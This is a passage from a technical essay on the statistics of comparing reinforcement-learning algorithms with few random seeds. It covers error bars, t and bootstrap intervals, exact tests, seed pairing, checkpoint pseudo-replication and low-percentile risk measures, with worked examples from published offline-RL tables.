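The same arithmetic applies before publication, when a researcher tries nine equally good versions of a new method and reports the best five-run mean. This raises the reported mean by 0.66σ on average, while a baseline with only one five-run mean gains nothing. Colas and colleagues noted in 2018 that some papers did something cruder and averaged only their best runs. Keeping the best five of ten runs raises the mean by 0.74σ on average.

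### What twenty seeds show

Faster simulators have made larger checks practical. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, where a policy must earn rewards while keeping a separate penalty, such as one for collisions, below a limit. They warn that results are very sensitive to the number of seeds, citing *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). They measured this by training eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, a total of 1,280 runs.

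Half the width of the 95% confidence interval around an algorithm's mean on a task was about 90% of that mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. These figures are averages over tasks, algorithms and both reward and cost. With three seeds, the intervals overlapped for most of training, and the order of the methods remained unclear.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little precision on most tasks. That fairly describes how fast the intervals shrink, but it is less helpful for ranking. Two methods whose scores differ by 10% are hard to separate when each is uncertain by 22%. Going from five seeds to 20 halves the standard error and, by the formula above, reduces the chance of a wrong order from 21% to 6% at a gap of half an SD. The team used ten seeds for its main comparison, where the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still about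 30% on the hardest.

On two tasks, one with a robot arm reaching for a target and one with an agent pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, so a researcher who stopped there would have had no warning that the next 17 would differ from them.

Rare failures can easily cause a wrong ranking. If one run in ten fails completely, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and the algorithm will then look more consistent than it is. Tomilin and colleagues report that on their hardest tasks the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy, which keeps the intervals wide even at 20 seeds.

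Failures like these also make the normal formula inaccurate. Suppose each run of algorithm A has an 80% chance of scoring 80 and a 20% chance of failing and scoring 20, for a true mean of 68, while algorithm B always scores 65. B ranks first whenever two or more of A's five runs fail, which happens 26% of the time. The formula, allowing for unequal SDs, gives 39%. Another 33% of the time, none of A's runs fails, so A appears to lead by 15 points with no variation between runs, although its true lead is 3.

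Running more seeds can't correct a comparison that treats the algorithms unequally. On the block-pushing task, three of the algorithms earned rewards of 25 to 34 at their original settings. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting, which limits how much the policy can change in an update, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards rose to about 81, and all three algorithms overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead of them.

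### A seed budget for language models

Few-seed comparisons are also common in the post-training of language models, where reinforcement learning improves an already trained model by rewarding, for example, correct answers to mathematics problems. A full run is expensive, and many results come from one to three seeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the sample-size formula given above to experiments whose accuracy had a seed SD of about 5 percentage points:

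| True gain in accuracy | Seeds per method for 80% power | Chance of a wrong order, 1 seed each | Chance of a wrong order, 5 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 24% | 6% |
| 3 points | 44 | 34% | 17% |
| 2 points | 99 | 39% | 26% |

The seed counts are Verma's, and the chances of a wrong order follow from the ranking formula. A fair test of a 2-point gain would take almost 200 training runs. With one run per method, the better method ranks first only slightly more than half the time.

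The 5-point SD comes from one practitioner's systems and could be quite different elsewhere. Because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the SD, reducing the SD can take less compute than adding seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, a training setup that stored the model's weights compressed to 4 bits had about a third of the usual seed SD, so the same claim needed six or seven seeds instead of 56.

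Verma also rechecked the book's earlier findings against this budget and retracted the claim that the 4-bit format caused no loss of quality, which rested on a single seed. But the book does not apply its rule consistently. One caption describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, although the formula requires 16. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, a t-test with three runs per algorithm detected a gap of one standard deviation only 16% of the time.

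### When are a few seeds enough?

A few runs are enough to rank two algorithms when the gap between them is large. If the true gap is two SDs, five runs of each give the wrong order less than once in a thousand comparisons. Requiring 20 seeds for every cell of every table would waste a lot of computing on comparisons that need only four or five.

In *ACSAC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that plans a short sequence of actions and decides how much of it to carry out before looking at the situation again. They tested it on 40 OGBench tasks in eight groups, first after offline training and then after further training online, with four seeds per task. After offline training, ACSAC succeeded 85% of the time on tasks with two cubes, against 67% for the next best method. After online training, it reached 98% on tasks with three cubes, against 69% and 64% for its closest rivals.

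Raising the number of seeds for ACSAC from four to eight changed no group's mean success rate by more than one point, either before or after the online phase. Gaps of 18 or 29 points are very unlikely to disappear when the means are this stable.

The check has limits. Each group's mean covers five tasks, so even the four-seed figure averages 20 runs. Several means were at or near 0% or 100%, where they had little room to vary. If the eight seeds include the original four, as seems likely, the mean moves by only half the difference between the old seeds' mean and the new seeds' mean.

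Chen and colleagues reran the winner but kept the rival algorithms' results from four seeds, so they did not retest the gaps between the algorithms. Selection is most likely to inflate the winner's score, so that score was the most useful one to rerun, and they found almost no inflation in it.

Four seeds are too few to settle some of the ACSAC comparisons. On the first of the four-cube tasks, a rival called DEAS averaged 45% after online training, with a 95% interval from 7% to 82%, so its rank could easily change with new seeds. On one group of puzzles, ACSAC and several rivals all reached 100%, and extra seeds would not separate them. In the giant ant maze, four seeds were enough to show that ACSAC was worse than ReBRAC after offline training alone. ACSAC succeeded 0% of the time with four seeds and again with eight, while ReBRAC averaged 47%.

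## What does the ± beside a score mean?

The number after the ± can be the standard deviation (SD), the standard error (SE) or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. One paper may therefore print an algorithm's score as 69 ± 5.3 and another as 69 ± 2.4 for the same five runs. If algorithm A's runs score 62, 66, 70, 71 and 76, their mean is 69 and their SD is 5.3. The SE is 5.3/√5 = 2.4, and the 95% interval extends 2.78 × 2.4 = 6.6 points either side of the mean.

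Extra runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments.

If algorithm B scores 55, 59, 63, 64 and 69, it has a mean of 62 and the same SD. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| After the ± | A | B | Ranges overlap? | How often such a range contains the true mean |
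|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 69 ± 5.3 | 62 ± 5.3 | yes | 91% |
| SE | 69 ± 2.4 | 62 ± 2.4 | no | 63% |
| 95% interval | 69 ± 6.6 | 62 ± 6.6 | yes | 95% |

A reader who sees the standard errors will probably conclude that A is better, while the 95% intervals make the comparison look undecided. A t-test gives p = 0.07.

If the caption names the quantity and the number of runs, the reader can convert that quantity into another. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 2.48 SDs with three runs, 1.24 with five and 0.72 with ten. None of these intervals gives the likely range of the next run's score. For a sixth run of A, the 95% range is 69 ± 16, which matters more to someone who will train one policy and deploy it.

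The conference checklist in *SEAR* (2026) asks authors to make clear whether error bars show the SD or the SE, but captions still need careful reading. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows 95% intervals as shading around its training curves but SDs on some of its bar charts. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the ± in the main table is the SD across 20 test tasks, so it doesn't measure variation between training seeds. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is clearer, reporting 95% Student's t intervals over five runs.

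### Why five runs need the t distribution

If the true SD were known, the mean ± 1.96 SEs would contain the true mean 95% of the time. With five runs, the SD has to be estimated from the same five scores. When those scores happen to lie close together, the estimated SD is too small and the interval is too short. Overall, the mean ± 1.96 estimated SEs contains the true mean only 88% of the time.

Student's t distribution allows for this extra uncertainty by using a larger multiplier:

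95% interval = mean ± t × SD/√n,

where t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for 20. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, notes that this interval is exact for normal scores, even with two runs.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the SD. The 95% confidence interval for the true SD extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so A's true SD could plausibly be from 3.2 to 15. For two algorithms with five runs each, one SD must be at least 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A table with ± 3 for one algorithm and ± 8 for another therefore doesn't establish that the first is more stable.

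The t distribution does not correct for lopsided scores. Owen quotes a guideline that a 95% t interval needs about (5.66 × skewness)² observations to reach at least 94% coverage, where skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is. A skewness of 1 would require about 32 runs. Scores from offline algorithms that occasionally fail completely can easily be that skewed, and if none of the five runs fails, the interval describes only the successful runs.

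### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. For algorithm A, a computer draws five scores with replacement from the original five, perhaps 62, 70, 70, 71 and 76, and takes their mean. It repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these means.

For A's scores, the percentile interval runs from 64.8 to 73.0, a width of 8.2 points against 13.1 for the t interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains why the bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples. Resampling treats the five scores as the whole population, which in effect divides the sum of squared distances by five instead of four and makes the SE too small by a factor of √(4/5) = 0.89. The percentile interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the SD, so it behaves roughly as if its multiplier were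 1.96 instead of 2.78. Together, these two effects reduce the width to about 63% of the t interval's, and coverage for normal scores falls to about 85%.

Drawing more resamples doesn't help. Five scores have only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples, or 126 if order is ignored, and 10,000 random draws just approximate that list more closely. (The bootstrap is less reliable still for a low percentile, which depends on one or two of the scores.)

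The bootstrap interval's narrowness can change a conclusion. The t interval for the difference between A and B is 7 ± 7.7, which includes zero, while the bootstrap interval runs from about 1 to 13 and excludes it. Colas and colleagues also compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm. Their bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564, whereas a t interval consistent with their p-value of 0.031 would be roughly 100 to 1,700. Both intervals wrongly exclude zero, but the false difference looks much more certain with the bootstrap because the lower end of its interval is further from zero.

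Colas and colleagues (2019) advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, sets a minimum of 100 seeds per algorithm and environment for bootstrap intervals on scores combined across environments. Outside reinforcement learning, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared t intervals with three kinds of bootstrap interval on nine measures of image segmentation. With samples of ten, the t intervals had significantly better coverage in every case.

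*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it assumes little about the scores, but its example has 30 runs, where the percentile interval for a mean would be only about 6% too narrow. *GraphNetz* (2026), a benchmarking toolkit, uses t intervals by default but lists the bootstrap's tighter intervals as a benefit when one seed scores far from the rest. That is a benefit only if the tighter interval still contains the true mean often enough, and with an outlying seed among five runs it probably does not. A better argument from the toolkit is that a bootstrap interval cannot include a success rate above 100%, because it never extends beyond the observed scores. For the same reason, though, it cannot allow for a failure worse than any in the sample.

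The bootstrap t variant computes a t statistic for every resample to estimate the multiplier from the data. Owen finds that its coverage is much better, but its intervals are long and vary widely. One resample in 625 repeats a single score five times, which makes the SD zero and the statistic infinite. For five roughly normal scores, the ordinary t interval is simpler.

### The smallest possible p-value

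Exact tests list every outcome that chance could have produced, so they don't need to assume that scores are normally distributed. If two algorithms have the same distribution of scores, the labels on their ten runs are arbitrary, and there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two labeled groups of five. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. Even if all five of A's runs beat all five of B's, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008.

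The Mann–Whitney test does this with ranks. Comparing each of one algorithm's five runs with each of the other's gives 25 pairs, and p falls below 0.05 only if the algorithm with fewer wins has at most two. In the example, B wins four, which gives p = 0.095.

Such a strict requirement makes real differences easy to miss. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with four baselines using this test and found no significant difference on one noisy task with five seeds. In a later simulation, the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times the new method's. The test detected this 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. When the experiment itself was extended to 15 seeds, p was below 0.002 against every baseline. (The simulation drew from the original five seeds, so its percentages are rough.)

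The limit is tighter for paired runs. An exact test on five pairs uses the 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the differences. If A wins all five pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so five pairs can't be significant at the 5% level, even if A wins each by 50 points. The minimum p-value is 0.031 with six pairs and 0.016 with seven, the number used in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026).

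Correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible again. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, tested the effect of a reward change on 24 outcomes, with seven paired seeds for each. Their correction required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24 = 0.0021. No result could have met that threshold with fewer than ten pairs, however large the effect. They rightly conclude that the evidence for an effect was insufficient, not that there was no effect.

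### Do overlapping intervals mean no difference?

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the means differ. The intervals separate only when the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their half-widths. That requirement is too strict, because one mean is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low. If both means have the same standard error (SE), the standard error of their difference is √2 × SE rather than 2 × SE.

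If B's mean were 61 instead of 62, with the same spread, the t-test would give p = 0.044. The two intervals, 62.4 to 75.6 and 54.4 to 67.6, would still overlap by about five points. With five runs each and equal SDs, the intervals stop overlapping only when p falls to 0.004. SE bars separate too early, once p falls below 0.20. The simplest solution is to calculate one interval for the difference and see whether it includes zero.

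### When does pairing help?

Two runs form a useful pair if some of the same luck affects both, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part. Let both algorithms have an SD of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between paired scores. Then

variance of the mean difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 90%, a correlation of zero changes nothing, and a negative correlation makes matters worse.

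Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reports very large gains from pairing seeds. The experiment trained tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed leads training towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding basic income seldom changes which one. The conditions favoured pairing because the two versions differed by only one policy instrument.

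Sharma also writes that pairing loses no efficiency when the correlation is zero. That is true of the variance, but an interval from five pairs uses a multiplier of 2.78, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3. Five pairs are too few to check the correlation, because even unrelated scores show one stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, 39% of the time. In the lists above, each of B's scores is 7 below A's only because both lists are in ascending order.

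Giving two algorithms the same seed numbers rarely makes their runs truly paired. A seed starts a stream of random numbers, and different programs use that stream differently. An algorithm with ten value networks may draw ten times as many initial weights as one with a single network before it chooses its first minibatch. The two algorithms then train on the data in different orders, although both runs are labelled "seed 3", and they would learn different things from the data even if the order were the same.

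Moumni and colleagues found this problem in a simulator that assigns electric cars to charging stations. The simulator drew station failures from the same random stream that the learning algorithm used. Across 42 pairs of runs with matching seeds, charging demand, which had its own stream, was identical within every pair, but the pattern of station failures differed in all 42. Separate streams can prevent this, but in offline training there is no simulated environment to share. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired, which is a sensible default.

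The pairs seem to be real in *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2026), an offline study of policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. One method, Q, steers this process towards actions with higher estimated values. Another, LRT+Q, does the same and also steers towards the better recorded actions when a statistical test finds enough evidence for them. The methods differ only in how they produce actions after training, so each seed appears to supply one trained model for both, and a lucky model raises both scores.

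The paper gives the SD of the per-seed gaps over ten seeds as well as the usual SDs, which is enough to calculate both kinds of interval:

| Dataset | Q, mean ± SD | LRT+Q, mean ± SD | Gain, unpaired 95% interval | Gain, paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 598 ± 216 | 615 ± 252 | −34% to 40% | −8% to 13% |
| Walker2d-medium | 2,282 ± 178 | 2,448 ± 196 | −0.4% to 15% | 2% to 12% |

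On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, the implied correlation is about 0.94 and pairing makes the interval 3.5 times narrower, but the order of the methods remains unclear. On Walker2d-medium, the implied correlation is about 0.63 and only the paired interval excludes zero. That result needs some caution, because Sun and Cheng report the best of 25 settings for LRT+Q and the best of five for Q, and neither interval corrects for this selection.

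### Counting checkpoints as runs

Five runs can produce hundreds of scores if the researcher evaluates many checkpoints. Treating all of them as independent observations is false replication, and it makes the SE far too small. Let each run have m checkpoints, and let ρ now be the correlation between checkpoints of the same run. Compared with independent scores, the variance of the overall mean grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, is therefore

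n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Five runs of 100 checkpoints with ρ = 0.5 have an effective sample size of 500/50.5 = 9.9, so the 500 scores are worth about ten independent observations. An SE calculated from 500 observations would be seven times too small, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only 22% of the time. Adding checkpoints can never raise the effective sample size above n/ρ, which here is 5/0.5 = 10.

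The correlation ρ between checkpoints from the same run is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. In the earlier invented example, the seed contributed a variance of 144 and the checkpoint 52, so ρ = 144/196 = 0.73. Five runs of ten checkpoints would then give as much information as 6.6 independent observations.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, avoids false replication by first averaging the checkpoints within each seed, as *PathBridger* does. With five runs, the t multiplier is 2.78 however many checkpoints go into each average, because the spread is still estimated from only five independent runs.

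Test questions and episodes raise the same issue. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses a bootstrap to compare two ways of training language-model agents, resampling the seeds first and the test items second. This is the right structure, but with only three seeds, one resample in nine draws the same seed three times. All three intervals exclude zero, yet an exact paired test on three seeds could not produce a p-value below 0.25.

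The sign test in *Endpoint Replay* (2026) counts wins over 120 pairs, from 12 Atari games with ten seeds each. Suppose one agent won every pair on seven games and lost every pair on the other five. Its 70 wins would give a one-sided p-value of 0.04, although winning seven of 12 games could easily happen by chance (p = 0.39). The 120 pairs can support a claim about those 12 games, but they provide only 12 observations of how the difference between the agents varies across games.

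*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows how an interval over episodes can mislead. Liu trained eight policies to balance a pole, combined rules extracted from them into a new policy, and compared it with a single trained policy on the same test episodes. The new policy scored 42 points higher, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 24 to 62, but on those episodes it scored 294 points lower than the best of the other trained policies.

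## What can a tenth percentile from five seeds tell?

Someone who trains and deploys one policy gets a single run, which may be much worse than the mean. Swazinna and colleagues therefore reported a low percentile in 2022. They argued that a mean would be much less appropriate because it doesn't reflect this risk.

They pooled the scores from the last 10% of checkpoints in five runs and reported the pool's tenth percentile with a standard error (SE). If each run had 1,000 evaluations, the pool would contain 5 × 100 = 500 scores, and the tenth percentile would be close to the 50th lowest. Reporting a low percentile makes sense for anyone who can't test policies before deployment, but that percentile depends on uncommon results, and five runs contain few of them.

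### The worst tenth of what?

A tenth percentile can be taken over runs, checkpoints or episodes, and it measures a different risk in each case. Suppose that every run of algorithm A produces the same policy, which scores 80 in 90% of episodes and 10 in the rest. In 90% of runs, algorithm B produces a policy that always scores 80, and in the rest it produces one that always scores 10. If a researcher pools single episodes from many runs, the two algorithms look identical, with a mean of 73 and a score of 10 in the worst 10% of episodes. If the researcher averages each run first, all of A's runs score 73, while 10% of B's score 10. A plant that uses A will do badly in about one episode in ten, while a plant that uses B has a 10% chance of getting a controller that does badly in every episode.

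*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates these risks by measuring both spread and risk over time within a run, across runs, and across repeated rollouts of one fixed policy. It measures spread with the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. For risk it uses CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average of a chosen fraction of the results, taken from the worst end.

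One measure of stability within a run applies CVaR to the drawdown, which is how far the current score lies below the best score so far. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) used it to compare the stability of individual runs. It detects late collapses well but misses a run that performs badly from the start, because such a run never has a high score to fall from.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to rollouts of fixed policies and the interquartile range to training runs. It explains that when the spread between runs is low, researchers need fewer runs to find the best agents. That is the right way to think about spread if researchers can test every agent in a simulator. An offline practitioner can't pick the best agent, so the spread between runs is a risk for them.

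The pool in the 2022 protocol combines variation between runs, variation between checkpoints and some test noise. In the earlier invented example, the seed contributed a variance of 144, the checkpoint 52 and a single episode 400. Averaging ten rollouts per score reduces the episode variance to 40, so the pool has a variance of 144 + 52 + 40 = 236, or an SD of 15.4. The tenth percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 SDs below the mean, which is 19.7 points here. For the policies' true quality it would be 17.9 points, so test noise makes the near-worst case look almost 2 points worse than it is.

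Unlike a percentile, CVaR also depends on how bad the worst runs are. If 5% of an algorithm's runs fail, its true tenth percentile over runs is the same whether those runs lose 20 points or destroy the plant. CVaR at 10% averages the worst 10% of runs, so it includes the failures. For normal scores, this CVaR is 1.75 SDs below the mean.

Five runs are too few to estimate CVaR at 10%. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a formula that multiplies the number of runs by the chosen fraction, rounds the product down to get the number of lowest scores to add, and divides their sum by the unrounded product. For the worst tenth of five runs, the product is 0.5, which rounds down to zero scores, so there is no estimate. With ten runs, the estimate is the worst score. With 15, it is the worst score divided by 1.5, which turns a score of 40 into about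 27.

### Five scores and a percentile

For five run scores in ascending order, x₁ to x₅, the usual interpolation gives

tenth percentile = x₁ + 0.4 × (x₂ − x₁).

This is how the scores 40, 68, 70, 72 and 75 gave 51.2 in the first section. If scores are normal with an SD of σ, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the mean and the second lowest 0.50σ below it. The formula therefore gives a value 0.6 × 1.16 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.90σ below the mean on average, while the true tenth percentile is 1.28σ below it. Small samples make the near-worst case look too good:

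| Runs | Average estimate, in SDs below the mean | Too good by | Chance that no run falls below the true tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 59% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 20 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 4% |

This makes comparisons with unequal numbers of seeds unfair. If a researcher runs one algorithm with five seeds and an equally good one with ten, the second will look 0.16σ worse on average, or 2.2 points with an SD of 14. The 2022 table may contain such comparisons. Its stated protocol uses five seeds, but the rows for four of its nine algorithms come from the MOOSE paper, whose latest online version, from July 2021, used ten.

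Some software instead returns the lowest score, which would be 40 in the example. This reduces the bias, since the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16σ below the mean, but no convention of this kind can return a value below the worst run.

The bootstrap has the same limit. Each run has a 90% chance of scoring above the true tenth percentile, so all five score above it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A nominal 95% bootstrap interval can therefore contain the true percentile at most 41% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one scores below the true percentile.

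The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution. If scores are normal, the natural estimate of the tenth percentile is the mean minus 1.28 SDs, or 65 − 18.2 = 46.8 in the example. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% lower limit of the mean minus 3.41 SDs, or about 17. Normality is also doubtful here, because four scores near 70 and one of 40 look more like four successes and a failure than five draws from a normal distribution.

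### One failed run in a pool

Pooling checkpoints turns five runs into hundreds of scores, but the tenth percentile can still depend on a single run, because a failed run usually contributes a whole block of bad scores. With 100 late checkpoints per run, one failed run supplies 100 of the 500 scores, or 20% of the pool. If those are the 100 lowest, the pool's tenth percentile is the median of the failed run's scores, however high the other four runs score.

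The reported tenth percentile therefore depends mainly on whether any of the five runs failed. If 5% of an algorithm's runs fail, the true tenth percentile is the score of a successful run, but 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of sets of five runs will include a failure. If 20% of runs fail, the true tenth percentile is the score of a failed run, but 0.8⁵ = 33% of sets will include no failures.

| True failure rate | True tenth percentile | Tables showing a collapse, 5 seeds | Tables showing a collapse, 20 seeds |
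|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a success | 23% | 8% |
| 20% | a failure | 67% | 79% |
| 30% | a failure | 83% | 96% |

With 20 seeds, it takes three failed runs to pull the percentile down, so a single failure no longer decides the result. But the improvement is modest at a 20% failure rate, because the expected number of failures is only four.

Five runs without a failure provide weak reassurance. Even if 45% of runs failed, all five would succeed 5% of the time.

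Results on several datasets can reveal more about an algorithm's failure rate than a single cell can. MOReL, which trains partly on data generated by a learned model, scored between −326.7 and −327.4 on all 13 datasets that included random actions. If only 20% of its runs failed, each of those cells would show a collapse 67% of the time, but all 13 would do so only 0.6% of the time. Assuming the same failure rate on every dataset, the rate is very probably above 27%. Swazinna and colleagues report that MOReL's policies drove the system to the outermost edge of its range of settings, where there was mostly no data, which is a consistent failure rather than the result of an unlucky seed.

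### The −243 cell

A single collapse is harder to interpret. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced WSBC, which keeps the weights of the policy network close to those of a network that imitates the behaviour policy. They too reported tenth percentiles, because one can't know beforehand which policies will perform well. Scores closer to zero are better, and on the datasets from the mediocre behaviour policy the results, with standard errors in brackets, were:

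| Share of random actions | WSBC | MOOSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −71.1 (0.2) | −83.3 (0.3) |
| 0.2 | −68.5 (0.1) | −76.6 (0.1) |
| 0.4 | −68.9 (0.1) | −75.0 (0.1) |
| 0.6 | −243 (1) | −71.1 (0.1) |
| 0.8 | −62.9 (0.2) | −69.7 (0.4) |
| 1 | −63.76 (0.04) | −64.11 (0.02) |

WSBC is ahead of MOOSE on five of the six datasets and 172 points behind on the other. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 comparison discusses that last result. The 2022 table reuses the 2021 number, so it is not a replication, and a misprint can't be ruled out.

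If the number is right, it could have come from one failed run out of five, from five failed runs, or from several runs that each swung between good and bad checkpoints. One failure in five runs gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of 0.5% to 72%, while five in five gives 48% to 100%. A practitioner who trained again with a new seed might well get a good policy if only one run had failed, but probably wouldn't if all five had.

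The mean would distinguish one failed run from five. It would be about −101 with four runs near −65 and one near −243, and about −243 if all five failed. Reporting all five scores would be better still, and would take hardly more space than a percentile and its SE.

WSBC's other cells give some indirect evidence, since none is worse than −134 and a run that had collapsed for most of its late checkpoints would have shown up in its cell. If every cell used five runs, 75 runs had no lasting collapse. The printed number for the remaining cell fits either one failed run or five. One failure among 80 runs would be a rare accident that could have happened on any of the datasets. Five failures in the same cell would be almost impossible by chance at such a low rate, so they would need a cause specific to that dataset, perhaps a poor transition model that all five runs shared.

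### Where the published standard error comes from

A result of −243 with an SE of 1 looks very precise. In the appendix to the latest version of the MOOSE paper, Swazinna and colleagues calculate the SE of a tenth percentile by multiplying the SE of the pooled mean by 1.7.

The factor has a sound derivation. Let q be the true percentile, with a share p of all scores below it. In a sample of N independent scores, the share below q varies around p with an SD of √(p(1 − p)/N). To turn an error in the share into an error in the score, one divides by the density of scores at q, written f(q). Where scores are dense, a small change in the score covers a large share of them, so the percentile is precise. This gives

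SE of the percentile = √(p(1 − p)/N) / f(q).

For a normal distribution, the density at q is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the position of the percentile in SDs from the mean. The formula becomes

SE of the percentile = (σ/√N) × √(p(1 − p))/φ(z).

With p = 0.1 and z = −1.28, the second factor is 0.3/0.1755 = 1.71, and σ/√N is the SE of the mean.

The factor of 1.71 is meant for large samples, but it works reasonably well for five independent run scores. It gives a typical error of 1.71σ/√5 = 0.76σ, while the interpolated percentile's actual typical distance from the true one, including bias, is 0.68σ.

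The main problem is the value of N. The formula assumes independent scores, and the MOOSE appendix acknowledges that the pooled values are not. For 500 pooled scores with an SD of 14, from five runs of 100 checkpoints each, treating the scores as independent gives an SE of 1.71 × 14/√500 = 1.07.

Suppose instead that checkpoints of the same run have a correlation of 0.5. The previous section showed that the SE of a mean would then be seven times too small. The SE of a percentile depends on how strongly checkpoints of one run tend to fall below q together. If scores are normal, the correlation between one checkpoint falling below q and another doing so is about 0.25. The effective sample size is then 500/(1 + 99 × 0.25), or about 20, and the SE rises from the printed 1.07 to about 5.4, roughly five times as large.

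The problem is worse when some runs fail completely, because nearly all of a failed run's checkpoints score below q and almost none of a successful run's do. The effective sample size is then close to the number of runs, and the scores no longer follow a normal curve. Almost all the uncertainty comes from how many of another five runs would fail, which a formula based on the spread of 500 pooled scores can't measure.

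If the WSBC paper used this formula, the SE of 1 for the −243 cell suggests that most of the pool was bad. Five runs near −243, with an SD of 13, would give an SE of 1 from 500 scores. One run near −243 and four near −65 would have an SD of about 71 and an SE of about 5 from 500 scores. That SE would round to 1 only with at least 6,600 scores. But the WSBC paper doesn't state how it calculated the SE. A bootstrap over pooled checkpoints would give a small value even with one failed run, because the tenth percentile would fall in the middle of that run's narrow range.

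### Two values for one cell

Published tables allow a direct test of these standard errors. The BRAC algorithm penalises the policy for departing from an estimate of the behaviour policy. The bad-0.4 dataset comes from the bad behaviour policy with 40% random actions. The latest version of the MOOSE paper gives BRAC's tenth percentile on this dataset as −264.6, with an SE of 8.1. The WSBC paper, from the same month, gives −199, with an SE of 7, and the 2022 comparison repeats that figure.

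The two figures differ by 65.6 points. If they estimated the same quantity from separate runs and both SEs were right, the SE of the difference would be √(8.1² + 7²) = 10.7. The gap would then be 6.1 SEs, which chance would almost never produce. If the true SEs were five times as large, as in the example above, the gap would be only 1.2 SEs, which chance could easily produce.

This changes how BRAC ranks against BCQ, which chooses among actions similar to the recorded ones and scored −234 (5) on the same dataset. BRAC is about 31 points worse than BCQ by one figure and 35 points better by the other, so the order would look secure to someone who read only one of the tables.

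The cause is uncertain. The 2022 comparison credits its BRAC figures to the journal version of the MOOSE paper, but −199 does not appear in any of the MOOSE paper's four online versions. The latest online version used ten seeds, the 2022 comparison describes five, and the WSBC paper doesn't state a number, so it is unclear how many seeds −199 is based on.

A difference in the number of seeds would shift the percentile in the right direction, since ten seeds give a lower tenth percentile on average than five. But the shift is only 0.16 SDs for normal scores, so explaining the gap would require an SD of about 400 points between runs, whereas every score in the 2022 table lies between −58 and −328. The gap could instead come from new runs, changed settings or a different variant of BRAC. Until someone reruns the experiment for that cell, the order of BRAC and BCQ on bad-0.4 is best treated as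 unknown.

### Percentiles from thousands of runs

Researchers working on safe policy improvement have studied bad runs with far larger samples. They aim to use a fixed dataset to learn a new policy that is very unlikely to be worse than the current one, called the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, a method that counts how often the dataset contains each action in each state. When the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. It can change the probabilities of the other actions to improve on the baseline.

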